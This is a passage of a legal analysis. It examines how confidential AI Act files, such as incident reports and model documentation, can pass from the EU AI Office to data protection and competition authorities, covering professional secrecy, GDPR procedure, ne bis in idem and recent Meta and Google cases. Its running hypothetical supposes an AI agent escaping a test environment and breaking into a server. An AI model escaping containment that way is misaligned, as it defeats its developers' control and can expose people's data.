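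The Court held that a competition authority could examine GDPR compliance where this was necessary to establish an abuse, but had to cooperate with the authorities responsible for the GDPR. The competition authority first had to check whether they or the Court had already ruled on the same or similar conduct, and it could not depart from such a ruling. It had to consult the data protection authority if it was unsure what a ruling covered, if that authority was already examining similar terms, or if it thought the terms broke the GDPR and nobody was investigating. The data protection authority had to respond within a reasonable time. If it did not, the competition authority could continue its investigation.

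The Court based these duties on the principle that national authorities "must assist each other, in full mutual respect". Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, who quote this passage, conclude that the same principle should bind market surveillance authorities and fundamental-rights bodies. The Treaty also applies this principle between the EU and its member states, so the Commission cannot simply ignore a national authority's request for help.

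The judgment gives a data protection authority a good reason to expect an answer, but it probably does not entitle the authority to a confidential file. The Court was mainly concerned that two regulators might interpret the GDPR differently. They can avoid this by exchanging views and explaining what each is investigating. Before its decision, the Bundeskartellamt had contacted two German data protection authorities and the Irish one, and they had confirmed that they were not investigating similar conduct. The Court did not have to decide whether any of these authorities could give another regulator a company's trade secrets or the answers it had received from the company.

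Spanish Banks is closer to that question. National authorities and the Commission had a treaty duty to cooperate in 1992, but the Court still required an "express provision". Professional secrecy is also in the Treaties, so a general duty to cooperate does not obviously override it. The duty of sincere cooperation is more useful for interpreting an existing sharing provision. For instance, it would support a generous reading of Article 77 and count against an AI regulator that ignored a data protection authority's request for months.

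### The EDPB's call for a clear legal basis

On 17 July 2026, the EDPB (2026) asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to share information, including confidential information. Its chair, Anu Talus, said working with other digital regulators had shown the need for stronger legislation. *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Talus mentioned practical challenges with the EU's laws on online platforms and large digital companies.

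The EDPB's call is not a legal ruling, but it is fairly strong evidence that data protection authorities do not think they have a general right to receive these files. The EDPB would have had little reason to ask if they believed that sincere cooperation already let them exchange confidential files. According to PPC Land, regulators normally cannot pass on confidential information without an explicit basis in law. Some laws do provide one, such as section 50f of Germany's competition act.

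According to PPC Land, the Commission found in its 2024 report on the GDPR that the special coordination groups set up under newer digital laws were not enough, and that regulators needed more structured ways to work together.

The new Article 77(1b), which the EU adopted only days before the EDPB's call, fills part of the gap for AI. It requires market surveillance authorities and fundamental-rights bodies to exchange information where this is necessary for "effective supervision or enforcement of this Regulation and the respective other Union legislation". Article 77(1b) does not mention confidential information, but Article 77(4) applies the confidentiality rules to whatever fundamental-rights bodies obtain, which would make little sense if they could receive only public documents.

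An exchange seems to be allowed even if it helps enforce only the AI Act or only the GDPR, because the paragraph refers to the authorities' "respective mandates" and Article 77(1) gives access for the other body's mandate alone. A developer might still argue from the word "and" that each exchange has to help enforce both. The exchange also runs in both directions, so a data protection authority may have to tell an AI regulator what it has learned from a GDPR investigation.

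Article 77(1b) does not mention the AI Office, so the EDPB's complaint still applies to most of the Office's files on models. The EDPB has published a *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*, but a cooperation agreement would not solve this problem. Regulators can use one to arrange contacts and procedures, but not to exempt themselves from professional secrecy. New legislation would need a Commission proposal and the approval of Parliament and the Council, and PPC Land notes that there is no fixed timetable for this.

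### The joint guidelines

The EDPB and the Commission are also writing guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. According to JD Supra, the EDPB told the AI Office in a November 2024 letter that it had started work. By October 2025, the EDPB and the Commission were working on the text together. In January 2026, the EDPB expected to issue the guidelines that year. Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* in June that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. The EDPB and the Commission do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

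The forthcoming guidelines may include little about sharing between authorities. An EDPB legal officer quoted by Roccia listed transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics, all of which mainly concern what companies have to do. The final version may also take a while. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), on the EU's online platform law, took just over a year from consultation draft to final adoption on 17 September 2026.

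Guidelines cannot create a legal basis that legislation lacks, but they could settle some practical questions. Most usefully, they could clarify whether the AI Office accepts requests under Article 77. If the Commission, as co-author, clearly stated that the Office does, the Office would find it hard to change its position later, though a court could still disagree.

### The hypothetical file

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical file, whose EU subsidiary is in Dublin, has reported the break-in at the Milan server to the AI Office and to Italy's cybersecurity agency, the ACN. The Italian and Irish data protection authorities want to know whether the agent exposed personal data, and they are particularly interested in the activity logs.

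The Italian data protection authority has the better route. It can request the report from the ACN under Article 77, because the ACN is a market surveillance authority and holds the report under the AI Act. The data protection authority can easily explain why it needs the logs. The ACN could object that it does not supervise the model, but no other national authority in Italy has the report. A request for the cloud annex is harder to justify, and the ACN would have good grounds for leaving it out.

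Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) might have nothing to request until the AI Office asked about the developer's chatbot under Article 75a. The DPC could then request the copy of the questions held by the Irish market surveillance authority, and learn from it which weakness worried the Office and perhaps roughly when the incident occurred.

Either authority could also ask the AI Office for the complete file. The Office would have to take the request seriously, but Article 77 probably does not oblige it to hand over a file about a model, and professional secrecy gives it a reason to refuse. The Office could more safely reply that there had been an incident that might interest the authority, and suggest that the authority ask the developer. Even that reply could disclose confidential information if the incident was not yet public, and would give the authority most of what it needed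 to start a GDPR investigation.

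## What a GDPR investigation does with AI Act material

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 reworded it, leaves the GDPR almost entirely intact. A developer therefore can't refuse to answer a privacy regulator on the ground that it has already told the AI Office everything.

### What an authority can demand by itself

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. Article 31 requires both to cooperate with a data protection authority on request. Under Article 58(1), the authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. It can also carry out audits, obtain access to personal data, and enter premises under the applicable procedural law. A company that refuses access risks the GDPR's highest fines.

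Trade secrets are rarely a good reason to refuse a data protection authority's request for material, because Article 54(2) of the GDPR binds the authority's members and staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

An authority can also ask for many AI Act documents by name, because the duty to write them is public. For example, signatories of the Code of Practice write a safety report on each new model. Without help from the AI Office, an authority could order a developer to produce the parts of that report that deal with personal data. The main limit is that the authority may demand only what it needs for its own tasks, so it would struggle to justify asking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

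### Breach notifications

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The report must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about it. The controller may supply these details in stages. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it did not have to report, which the authority can ask to see.

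The Code of Practice allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, so if the same event exposed personal data, a data protection authority should usually hear about it first.

Talus (2026) reports in *EDPB high level meeting in Dublin further deepens consistency and enforcement cooperation* that the EDPB has published a template for breach notifications. A developer may therefore have to describe one event on two forms, for two regulators, within a few days. An authority that later obtained both forms could compare them, and a developer that had played down the privacy consequences on one would have to explain the discrepancy.

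When an authority sets a fine, Article 83(2) of the GDPR requires it to consider how it learned of the infringement, and in particular whether the company told it. The GDPR does not guarantee leniency to companies that notify, but a developer that informed only the AI Office could lose any credit for notifying.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act goes further, allowing authorities to use a breach notification in proceedings to fine the company that sent it only if the company agrees. It is debatable whether a member state may restrict GDPR enforcement in this way. The protection covers notifications under the GDPR but not incident reports under the AI Act, and it would not bind the Irish authority.

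In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring companies to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and giving them 96 hours to do so. If adopted, the change would mean that authorities hear about fewer breaches directly, which would make the AI Office's incident reports more valuable to them.

### What the AI Office's file would add

An agent that escapes from a test environment without touching any personal data causes no breach under the GDPR, so a data protection authority might never hear about it. The authority might still want to know, because the same weakness in a product on sale could expose users' conversations. The AI Office's file would be useful mainly as a way for the authority to learn that the escape had happened.

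The developer's internal risk assessments could help to establish fault. The Court of Justice held in Deutsche Wohnen (2023) that an authority may fine a company under the GDPR only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. If the developer's safety report had warned, months before the escape, that agents in testing could reach the internet and copy data, it would be good evidence that the developer knew about the risk and did too little. The authority can demand such assessments from the developer, but it is much easier to know what to request after seeing them.

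Test results can help an authority decide whether the GDPR applies to the model itself, which it does if the model is not anonymous. In an opinion of December 2024, the EDPB took the view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it, and the EDPB included tests against extraction attacks in the evidence that authorities should examine.

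A data protection authority can order a developer to hand over the tests it has run. The Commission's tests are harder to get, because the developer may have neither the results nor any logs of what the testers looked at. These results are probably the hardest part of the AI Office's file for the authority to replace, although many would concern subjects such as cyberattacks that have little to do with privacy.

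### Where authorities have found their facts

The best-known GDPR case against an AI developer began with news reports of a data breach at ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted on those reports in March 2023, according to OpenAI's account as summarised in the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy. It then sent OpenAI two sets of questions, which the company answered in May and November 2023.

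In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the breach, had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis, had given users too little information, and had no system for checking their age. OpenAI had also failed to run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

The Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings. On 15 February 2024 the Irish DPC had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which made the DPC the lead authority for OpenAI across the EU. The court followed a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent the DPC only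 its file on the continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for treating ended and continuing infringements differently.

*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali imposed the fine, is no longer on the authority's website. The removal is temporary, according to a notice there. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

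The Garante could not have relied on an AI Act file, because developers' duties to the AI Office began only in August 2025. But the case shows how a company's answers can pass from one regulator to another under the GDPR. Other national authorities that had been investigating OpenAI sent their files to Ireland's DPC once it became the lead authority, so the DPC may hold answers that OpenAI gave to several other regulators.

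The DPC's own investigations of Grok, the AI model that xAI develops and X offers on its platform, also draw more on public information than on information from other regulators. The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of public posts on X to train Grok. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently generated with Grok. The DPC said it had been in contact with X since media reports first appeared some weeks earlier. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for the processing, built in data protection from the start, and assessed the risks beforehand. It does not appear to have reached a decision on the images.

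The DPC also gets information without opening an inquiry. At the DPC's request, X stopped training models on information about third parties that its AI agent had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. The DPC's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, describes several weeks of contact with global technology companies about agents and model training. These talks can matter for enforcement. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its supervision of AI since 2021, has a section on what happens when supervisors find evidence of non-compliance.

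Both the ChatGPT breach and the Grok images were visible to users, so journalists could report them. An authority would depend much more on the AI Office for information about an incident that happened inside a developer's test environment and never became public.

### A document's path through a cross-border case

Large AI products usually have users in many countries. The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads the case, and the authorities of other affected countries take part as "authorities concerned". Article 60 of the GDPR already requires these authorities to exchange all relevant information, but it doesn't list the documents in detail and sets few deadlines. National law mostly determines when a company may see the file.

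Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, the European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), will change this. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, and applies from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Its rules on cooperation and file access cover only complaints that people make, and investigations that authorities open on their own initiative, after that date. If an investigation of the hypothetical file began today, the old rules would apply until it ended.

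In a case under the new rules, a document could pass through these steps:

| Step | Time limit | Who can read it | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead authority collects the document | None | The authority's staff | Professional secrecy; a company that submits a document must mark confidential passages and give reasons |
| The lead authority shares it through an electronic "cooperation file" | One week | The other authorities concerned | They must keep confidential whatever is confidential under the first authority's national law |
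| The lead authority sends the company its preliminary findings | The company has three to six weeks to reply | The company and any complainant, through a separate "administrative file" | No access to other people's confidential information or to correspondence between data protection authorities |
| The lead authority circulates a draft decision | 15 months, plus up to 12 in complex cases | The other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object | Same as for the cooperation file |
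| The EDPB settles any dispute | Up to four weeks to check the objections, then usually one or two months | EDPB members | The EDPB may keep its discussions confidential |
| The lead authority adopts its decision | One month | The company; a complainant gets a redacted version or a summary | Confidential passages stay out of the complainant's version |

The one-week deadline for sharing information will probably matter most for onward use. The lead authority will have to share its requests for information, the answers, and documents from other uses of its investigative powers. If it obtains an incident report from the developer, authorities in up to 30 countries could have it within a week. Authorities may also assign more staff to each other's cases. Talus reports that in July 2026 the EDPB discussed greater use of joint operations and whether authorities that receive complaints could provide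 resources to the lead authority.

The procedural regulation protects the confidentiality of information that authorities exchange but does not limit how they may use it. For mutual assistance, in which one authority formally asks another for help, Article 61(3) of the GDPR allows the authorities to use the information exchanged only for the purpose of the request. Article 60, on cooperation in cross-border cases, has no such limit. A German authority that read an incident report in an Irish cooperation file might therefore try to pass it to another German regulator under section 50f of the competition act, if no other rule prevented it.

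Missing a deadline does not make a decision invalid. The 15-month period starts when the lead authority confirms that it is competent, a step that the regulation sets out only for complaints. It is therefore unclear when the period starts if an authority opens a case on its own initiative after reading an incident report. If a lead authority extends the deadline and then misses it, another authority that has warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country.

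### What the developer can see

The preliminary findings must list the evidence that the authority relies on. The authority may then base its draft decision only on facts that the company has had a chance to comment on. The developer should therefore find out if the authority uses an AI Act document as evidence, but nothing requires the authority to list a document that it uses only as a lead.

A developer might still learn from the administrative file in a GDPR investigation that its incident report had been passed on. The regulation excludes correspondence between "supervisory authorities", which in the GDPR means data protection authorities. It does not expressly exclude letters from a market surveillance authority or the AI Office, although the AI Act's own rules on file access do exclude letters from the AI Office. The data protection authority could reply that such a letter was confidential,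 or that it arrived before the investigation and never became part of the file.

A developer that submits documents directly to a data protection authority should mark its trade secrets straight away. The authority can set a deadline of up to six weeks for justifying each confidentiality claim, and if the developer doesn't respond, the authority may assume that nothing in the document is confidential. If another regulator supplied the document, the developer may not know there is anything to mark. Its best protection is then any confidentiality markings it put on the copy it sent to the AI Office.

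The authority may disclose even a trade secret if this is necessary to prove an infringement. For each document, it must weigh the need for disclosure against the possible harm.

### Two fines for the same conduct

An AI Act fine and a GDPR fine for the same conduct could breach the rule against double punishment, *ne bis in idem*, in Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The leading case is *bpost* (C-117/20), which the Court of Justice decided in March 2022.

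In 2011 Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost, the national postal company, €2.3 million over a discount scheme that it considered discriminatory. The following year Belgium's competition authority fined bpost about €37 million because it considered the scheme an abuse of a dominant position. A court later annulled the first fine after finding that the scheme did not discriminate. bpost argued that this final judgment ruled out the second fine.

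The Court held that the rule depends on whether the facts are identical, even if the two laws protect different interests. But it allowed a second set of proceedings and a second penalty on several conditions:

- The law must be clear enough for a company to predict that it could face both, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The two sets of proceedings must pursue complementary aims and deal with different aspects of the conduct.
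- The authorities must coordinate sufficiently and act close together in time.
- The second authority must take the first penalty into account, so that the total matches the seriousness of the conduct.

In 2023 the Court considered two fines on Volkswagen over its diesel emissions, one of €5 million from Italy's competition authority and one of €1 billion from a German prosecutor. It did not see the required level of coordination between the two authorities, which left the Italian fine in serious doubt.

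This gives AI and privacy regulators a good reason to talk to each other. They need to know at least who is investigating which conduct, when each expects to decide, and how large any fine will be. They could exchange this without handing over an incident report or its logs, so *bpost* supports sharing information about cases more clearly than it supports sharing the evidence in them. The judgment is also not the "express provision" that *Spanish Banks* requires before a second authority may rely on a document.

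The lack of a legal basis for sharing files about models could help a developer. If no rule makes it predictable that the Commission and a data protection authority will coordinate, the developer can argue that the second fine fails the first condition. The authorities would probably reply that their general duty of sincere cooperation is enough to meet it.

The AI Act partly addresses the problem of repeated fines. Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider fines that other authorities have already imposed under different laws for the same act, and Article 75c extends this to the AI Office when it fines the companies behind products such as ChatGPT. Article 101, on fines for model providers, has no express equivalent, although the Commission must still respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

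Two recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deal with overlapping penalties. Under recital 15, the bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material do not prevent criminal prosecution, but member states must respect *ne bis in idem* if the AI Act penalty is itself criminal in nature. Recital 32 covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The authorities that enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act should exchange views regularly and take into account final fines on the same provider for the same conduct, including fines under other EU or national rules. A GDPR fine over Grok's images could therefore reduce a later fine on X under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act if both fines were for the same conduct.

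*Ne bis in idem* applies only after a final decision on the merits, so the Rome judgment would not stop Ireland from taking up the case against OpenAI. The facts must also be identical, not just similar. One incident can involve several separate failings, and regulators may each punish a different one.

### The hypothetical file

The Garante may learn of the break-in at the Milan server before the AI Office does. If the server held personal data, the company responsible for that data probably has to notify the Garante within 72 hours. The developer has a separate duty to notify only if the escape exposed data that the developer was responsible for, such as its users' conversations.

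In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB took the view that a company's EU headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it takes the decisions about the processing and has the power to carry them out. The developer's EU subsidiary is in Dublin, but if staff outside the EU designed and ran the agent test, the developer might have no lead authority for it, in Ireland or elsewhere. The Garante and other national authorities could then each investigate and send the developer separate questions about the same logs.

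If the DPC does lead, it can order the developer to hand over the logs, its record of breaches and any risk assessment for the test. It would have a harder time demanding the cloud annex. The annex would be relevant if the cloud partner stored the logs, since the GDPR requires a contract between a controller and its processor, but the price and exclusivity terms would have little to do with privacy.

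The risk of double punishment would depend on what each regulator chose to punish. The Commission might fine the developer for failing to assess the risk that an agent could escape, while the DPC might fine it for keeping users' conversations in the logs for too long. Those are different facts, so both fines could probably stand. If the DPC instead fined the developer for failing to contain the agent, the two cases would overlap much more. The DPC would then be wise to contact the AI Office well before its draft decision and keep a record of the contact.

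## Competition enforcers and other Commission departments

An AI Office file can reach a competition enforcer without leaving the Commission. The Commission's competition department enforces the EU bans on restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. The digital policy department, which houses the AI Office, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA). The two departments jointly enforce the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital companies ("gatekeepers"). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 10% under the DMA, or 20% for repeated DMA breaches.

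### Is an internal transfer a disclosure?

Article 78 of the AI Act probably does not prevent the AI Office from sharing a developer's documents with the Commission's competition officials. The article binds the whole Commission, so those officials have the same duty of confidentiality as the AI Office.

However, the EU courts have limited how the Commission uses information even when it stays within the Commission. In the PVC case, the Commission could not simply move documents from one cartel file to another, although the same department handled both. It would be odd if the AI Office could move an incident report into a cartel file more freely. The Commission could reply that the regulation behind the PVC case expressly limited the purposes for which information could be used, while the AI Act has no such clause for models. The developer would then have to argue that professional secrecy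 implies a limit, as in Spanish Banks.

An internal transfer is probably not a disclosure, and this matters more for leads. The Office needs a legal basis to send a document to a national authority, and the developer can contest the release of business secrets beforehand. Neither safeguard clearly applies inside the Commission. An AI Office official could mention an exclusive contract in a meeting, and the competition department could start asking about it the next day.

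Competition officials might also learn the facts through routine consultation within the Commission. Its rules of procedure require a department preparing a decision to consult other departments with an interest in it, so the competition department could see a draft AI Act decision against a developer before the Commission adopts it.

Some rules restrict sharing within the Commission. For products such as ChatGPT, the purpose limit in Article 75a(8) applies there too. The data protection rules for EU institutions could keep the activity logs in the hypothetical file out of a competition case, but they would give little protection to the annex on the cloud deal because it contains hardly any personal data.

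The EU courts can also annul a decision if an institution used a power mainly for a purpose other than the one for which it was granted. This would cover a formal demand by the AI Office made mainly to help the competition department. But the company would need objective, relevant and consistent evidence of the real purpose, and most of that evidence would be in the Commission's internal emails.

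The company would probably not see those emails in a competition case either. The main procedural law for EU competition cases is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003). Article 27 gives a company access to the Commission's file but excludes internal documents, which would presumably include a note from the AI Office. If the competition department wanted to rely on the incident report itself, it would have to let the company comment on any objections based on the report.

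### What the purpose clauses cover

The laws that the Commission's other departments enforce have their own rules on the use of information:

| Provision | Information covered | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 28(1) | Information collected through sector inquiries, requests, interviews and inspections | The purpose for which the authority acquired it, apart from exchanges with other competition authorities and national courts |
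| Merger Regulation, Article 17(1) | Information acquired by applying the Merger Regulation | The relevant request, investigation or hearing |
| DMA, Article 36(1) to (3) | Information collected under the DMA | The DMA; in two cases, also merger control or the GDPR |
| DSA, Article 84 | Information acquired or exchanged under the DSA | No written limit on use, only a ban on disclosing professional secrets |

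All four cover information that officials obtained under the law in question, so none of them restricts the use of AI Act material received from another authority. For example, Article 28 does not prevent the competition department from using an incident report it receives from the AI Office, because the department did not collect the report with its competition powers. Any restriction has to come from the AI Act or general principles of EU law.

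These clauses protect companies mainly against transfers in the other direction. Suppose the competition department demands the cloud contract and finds that it describes weak security at the data centre. Article 28 would stop the AI Office from using the contract as evidence in an AI Act case. The clause in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Professional secrecy* is stricter still. It limits the use of information from a merger review to the particular request, investigation or hearing, so the Commission cannot freely reuse it even in another merger case.

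The DMA, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2022), permits a second use of some information that gatekeepers must give the Commission. In the text published by Better Regulation, Article 36 lets authorities use information about certain planned acquisitions for EU and national merger control, and audited descriptions of how gatekeepers profile consumers for enforcing the GDPR. The AI Act has no comparable clause allowing the Commission to use model documentation or incident reports in competition cases. A developer could cite this difference as evidence that such use needs express permission.

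### The Digital Services Act

Article 84 of the DSA forbids officials to disclose professional secrets but does not limit how they may use them. In Ireland, staff of the national media regulator commit a criminal offence if they contravene Article 84 without a reasonable excuse (Law Reform Commission, *Digital Services Act 2024*, 2024). But an official who used a document in another case without revealing it to anyone would not obviously have broken this rule.

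The consent rule in recital 32 of the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act partly fills the gap. The Commission would find the rule awkward to ignore, since the same department enforces both laws.

The recital also lets DSA officials consult the AI Office when they review the risk assessment of a very large platform with a built-in AI system. They may ask for the Office's opinion on any risk assessment carried out under the AI Act and on whether any of the Act's prohibitions apply. The recital does not specify how much detail the Office may give. An opinion that a platform had seriously underestimated a risk could prompt a DSA investigation even if the Office never sent the documents behind it.

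X is a likely example. The Commission opened a DSA investigation into Grok's deployment on X in January 2026, and since August the AI Office has supervised AI systems built into very large platforms. If the Office asked X how it prevents Grok from generating sexual images of real people, recital 32 would require the DSA team to get X's agreement before using the answer. X might well agree if the answer helped its case.

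### A duty to report to competition authorities

Article 74(2) is the only provision of the AI Act written specifically for competition enforcers. It requires market surveillance authorities to report annually to the Commission and the relevant national competition authorities any information from their market surveillance that may be "of potential interest" for applying EU competition rules. The July 2026 amendments did not change it.

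The threshold is low, because the information only has to be potentially interesting. If Germany's Bundesnetzagentur was investigating a recruitment tool for unrelated reasons and learned that the model's developer banned its customers from using rival models, it would have to report this to the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority. But the reports are annual, so the information may arrive many months after the discovery. The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have required authorities to report "without delay".

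Article 74(2) seems to make it lawful for a competition authority to receive the information and use it as a lead. It is less clear whether the authority could also use it as evidence. The article names competition enforcement as the purpose of the report, which supports that use, but it requires authorities to report information rather than hand over documents, and it does not mention evidence. In Spanish Banks, a duty to send documents to national authorities was not enough to let them rely on the documents. A court might therefore expect a competition authority to prove the facts with evidence gathered under its own powers.

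It is also uncertain whether the AI Office has this duty. The same arguments apply as for requests under Article 77, but the case for a duty is weaker here because Article 75a(8) restricts the information the Office collects about products such as ChatGPT to AI Act purposes. For models, Article 74(2) probably does not apply to the Office.

### Exchange between competition authorities

The Commission and the national competition authorities form the European Competition Network. Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 allows them to give each other "any matter of fact or of law, including confidential information" and to use it in evidence. The regulation still refers to Articles 81 and 82 of the old treaty, which are now Articles 101 and 102.

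There are three main conditions:

- The authorities must exchange the information in order to apply Article 101, on restrictive agreements, or Article 102, on abuse of a dominant position.
- They may use it as evidence only for that purpose and only on the subject matter for which the sending authority collected it.
- They may use it to apply national competition law only in the same case, alongside EU competition law, and only if the outcome is the same.

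This replaced the strict rule in Spanish Banks for exchanges within the network. A German official can now rely on a contract that the Commission obtained in an investigation of the same deal, but not to prove a different infringement. GVH, Hungary's competition authority, likewise says that exchanged information can be used to penalise companies only for the purpose for which it was originally collected.

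The rules are stricter for penalties on individuals. An authority may use exchanged evidence to penalise an individual if the sending authority's law has similar penalties for individuals. If it does not, the receiving authority may use the evidence only if it was collected with the same protection for that person's rights of defence as the receiving country provides, and it cannot use the evidence to impose a prison sentence.

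Irish law allows prison sentences for managers who take part in cartels, but the Commission can fine only companies. If the Commission sent Ireland evidence that two AI companies had fixed prices, the Irish authority therefore could not use it to have a manager imprisoned. It might still be able to use the evidence to fine the manager, provided that the Commission had protected the manager's rights to the standard Irish law requires.

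Competition law also protects companies that confess. Many authorities reduce or cancel the fine of a cartel member that reports the cartel. Under a 2019 EU directive, national authorities can generally share the company's confession with each other only if the company agrees or has also applied for leniency from the receiving authority. The AI Act has no similar protection for a developer that reports an incident.

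### Can AI Act material enter the network?

Read literally, Article 12 allows the AI Office to share an incident report. It gives the power to exchange information to "the Commission", which includes the AI Office, and "any matter of fact" is broad enough to cover such a report.

But a national authority probably could not use the report as evidence of an abuse of a dominant position. Article 12(2) limits use in evidence to the subject matter for which the information was collected, and the AI Office collects incident reports to supervise AI models. The limit applies only to evidence, so an authority that received the report could still use it as a lead.

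Article 11(2) might give national authorities another way to obtain an AI Office file. It requires the Commission to send them the most important documents it has collected for certain competition decisions. On request, it must also give them "other existing documents necessary for the assessment of the case". A national authority could argue that this includes an AI Office file, but it probably means only documents from competition investigations, since the article is about cooperation in competition cases. Even if it does include AI Office files, the developer could claim that the file contained business secrets and ask for a decision that it could challenge before the Commission sent the file.

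National authorities could also pass information to the Commission. Article 18(6) requires the governments and competition authorities of member states to give the Commission all the information it needs for its competition duties. If a national ministry held AI Act material, the Commission's competition department could ask the ministry for it. It is less clear whether the duty extends to an independent market surveillance authority. Even where the duty applies, it does not necessarily allow the Commission to use the information as evidence.

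A rival company might try to obtain the material through a national court. In a lawsuit under EU competition law, Article 15 lets the court ask the Commission for "information in its possession", which, read literally, could also include the AI Office's files. The Commission must protect professional secrets when it answers, and would have good grounds for withholding an incident report that had little to do with competition.

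The network is much more useful once a competition authority has obtained a document using its own powers. For example, if the competition department learns of a cloud contract from the AI Office and then obtains the contract itself, it can send that copy to a national authority investigating the same deal. The national authority can use that copy as evidence, though it could not have used the AI Office's copy.

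### What a competition enforcer would look for

Most of an AI Act file is about safety, but some of it would interest a competition official. Model documentation describes the chips and computing time used in training, how the developer obtained its data, and how it distributes the model. A safety report might mention which companies can use a model that the developer has not released publicly. An incident report might name the cloud provider that hosted a test and explain why the developer could not move it elsewhere.

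Contracts would be more useful, but the AI Act does not require developers to submit them routinely. A competition enforcer can demand them directly. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can request all necessary information from any company, including a suspected company's customers and suppliers. It can also inspect offices and copy business records. If it suspects a problem across an industry, it can open a sector inquiry under Article 17 and ask companies for all their agreements without accusing any of them of an infringement.

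A company may decline to answer a simple request from the Commission, but it must answer one made by formal decision. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for a misleading answer to either, which is €100 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If that company ignored a formal decision, the Commission could add up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €1.4 million, for each day of delay.

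The Commission has already asked about AI partnerships in this way. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, so their partnership did not need merger approval. It then asked the companies for more information on whether exclusivity clauses in their agreement could harm competitors. It had no AI Act disclosures to use at the time, because developers did not yet have to submit anything to the AI Office.

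AI Act material is harder to replace when a company gives a technical or safety reason for excluding a rival. For example, a developer might cut off a competitor's access to its model and claim that the competitor's product was dangerous. If the developer had told the AI Office a month earlier that the same product posed little risk, the competition department would want to see that statement. It could request the developer's correspondence with the Office, but it would need to know that the statement existed.

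### Current AI cases

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that EU and US regulators are examining whether a few companies could monopolise important parts of the AI industry. The main European cases so far have involved public business terms or visible product features, so the Commission has had little need for safety disclosures.

The most advanced case concerns WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving only Meta AI. Meta let rivals back in on 4 March 2026, for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as at first sight equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. This was the second time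 it had imposed interim measures under Regulation 1/2003, after a case against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta said it would appeal and accused the Commission of giving some of the world's largest companies a paid service for free. The Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified excluding the assistants, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. An AI Office file could matter in this kind of dispute. If a company had described the load on its systems differently to the Office, the competition department could test the company's argument against that account.

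The WhatsApp case also shows how the network divides work. When the Commission opened its investigation in December 2025, it left out Italy, where the national competition authority was already pursuing Meta over the same policy. If the Commission opens proceedings covering the same conduct and market, Article 11(6) removes national authorities' power to apply Articles 101 and 102 to that conduct. A developer facing a Commission case would then face less risk of a national competition case on the same facts.

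AI Act documentation is more relevant to another investigation, which the Commission opened into Google in December 2025. The Commission is examining whether Google used publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI services on unfair terms, while preventing rival developers from training on YouTube videos. The description of training data in Google's model documentation could help the competition department decide what to ask, though the department can also demand the same information directly from Google.

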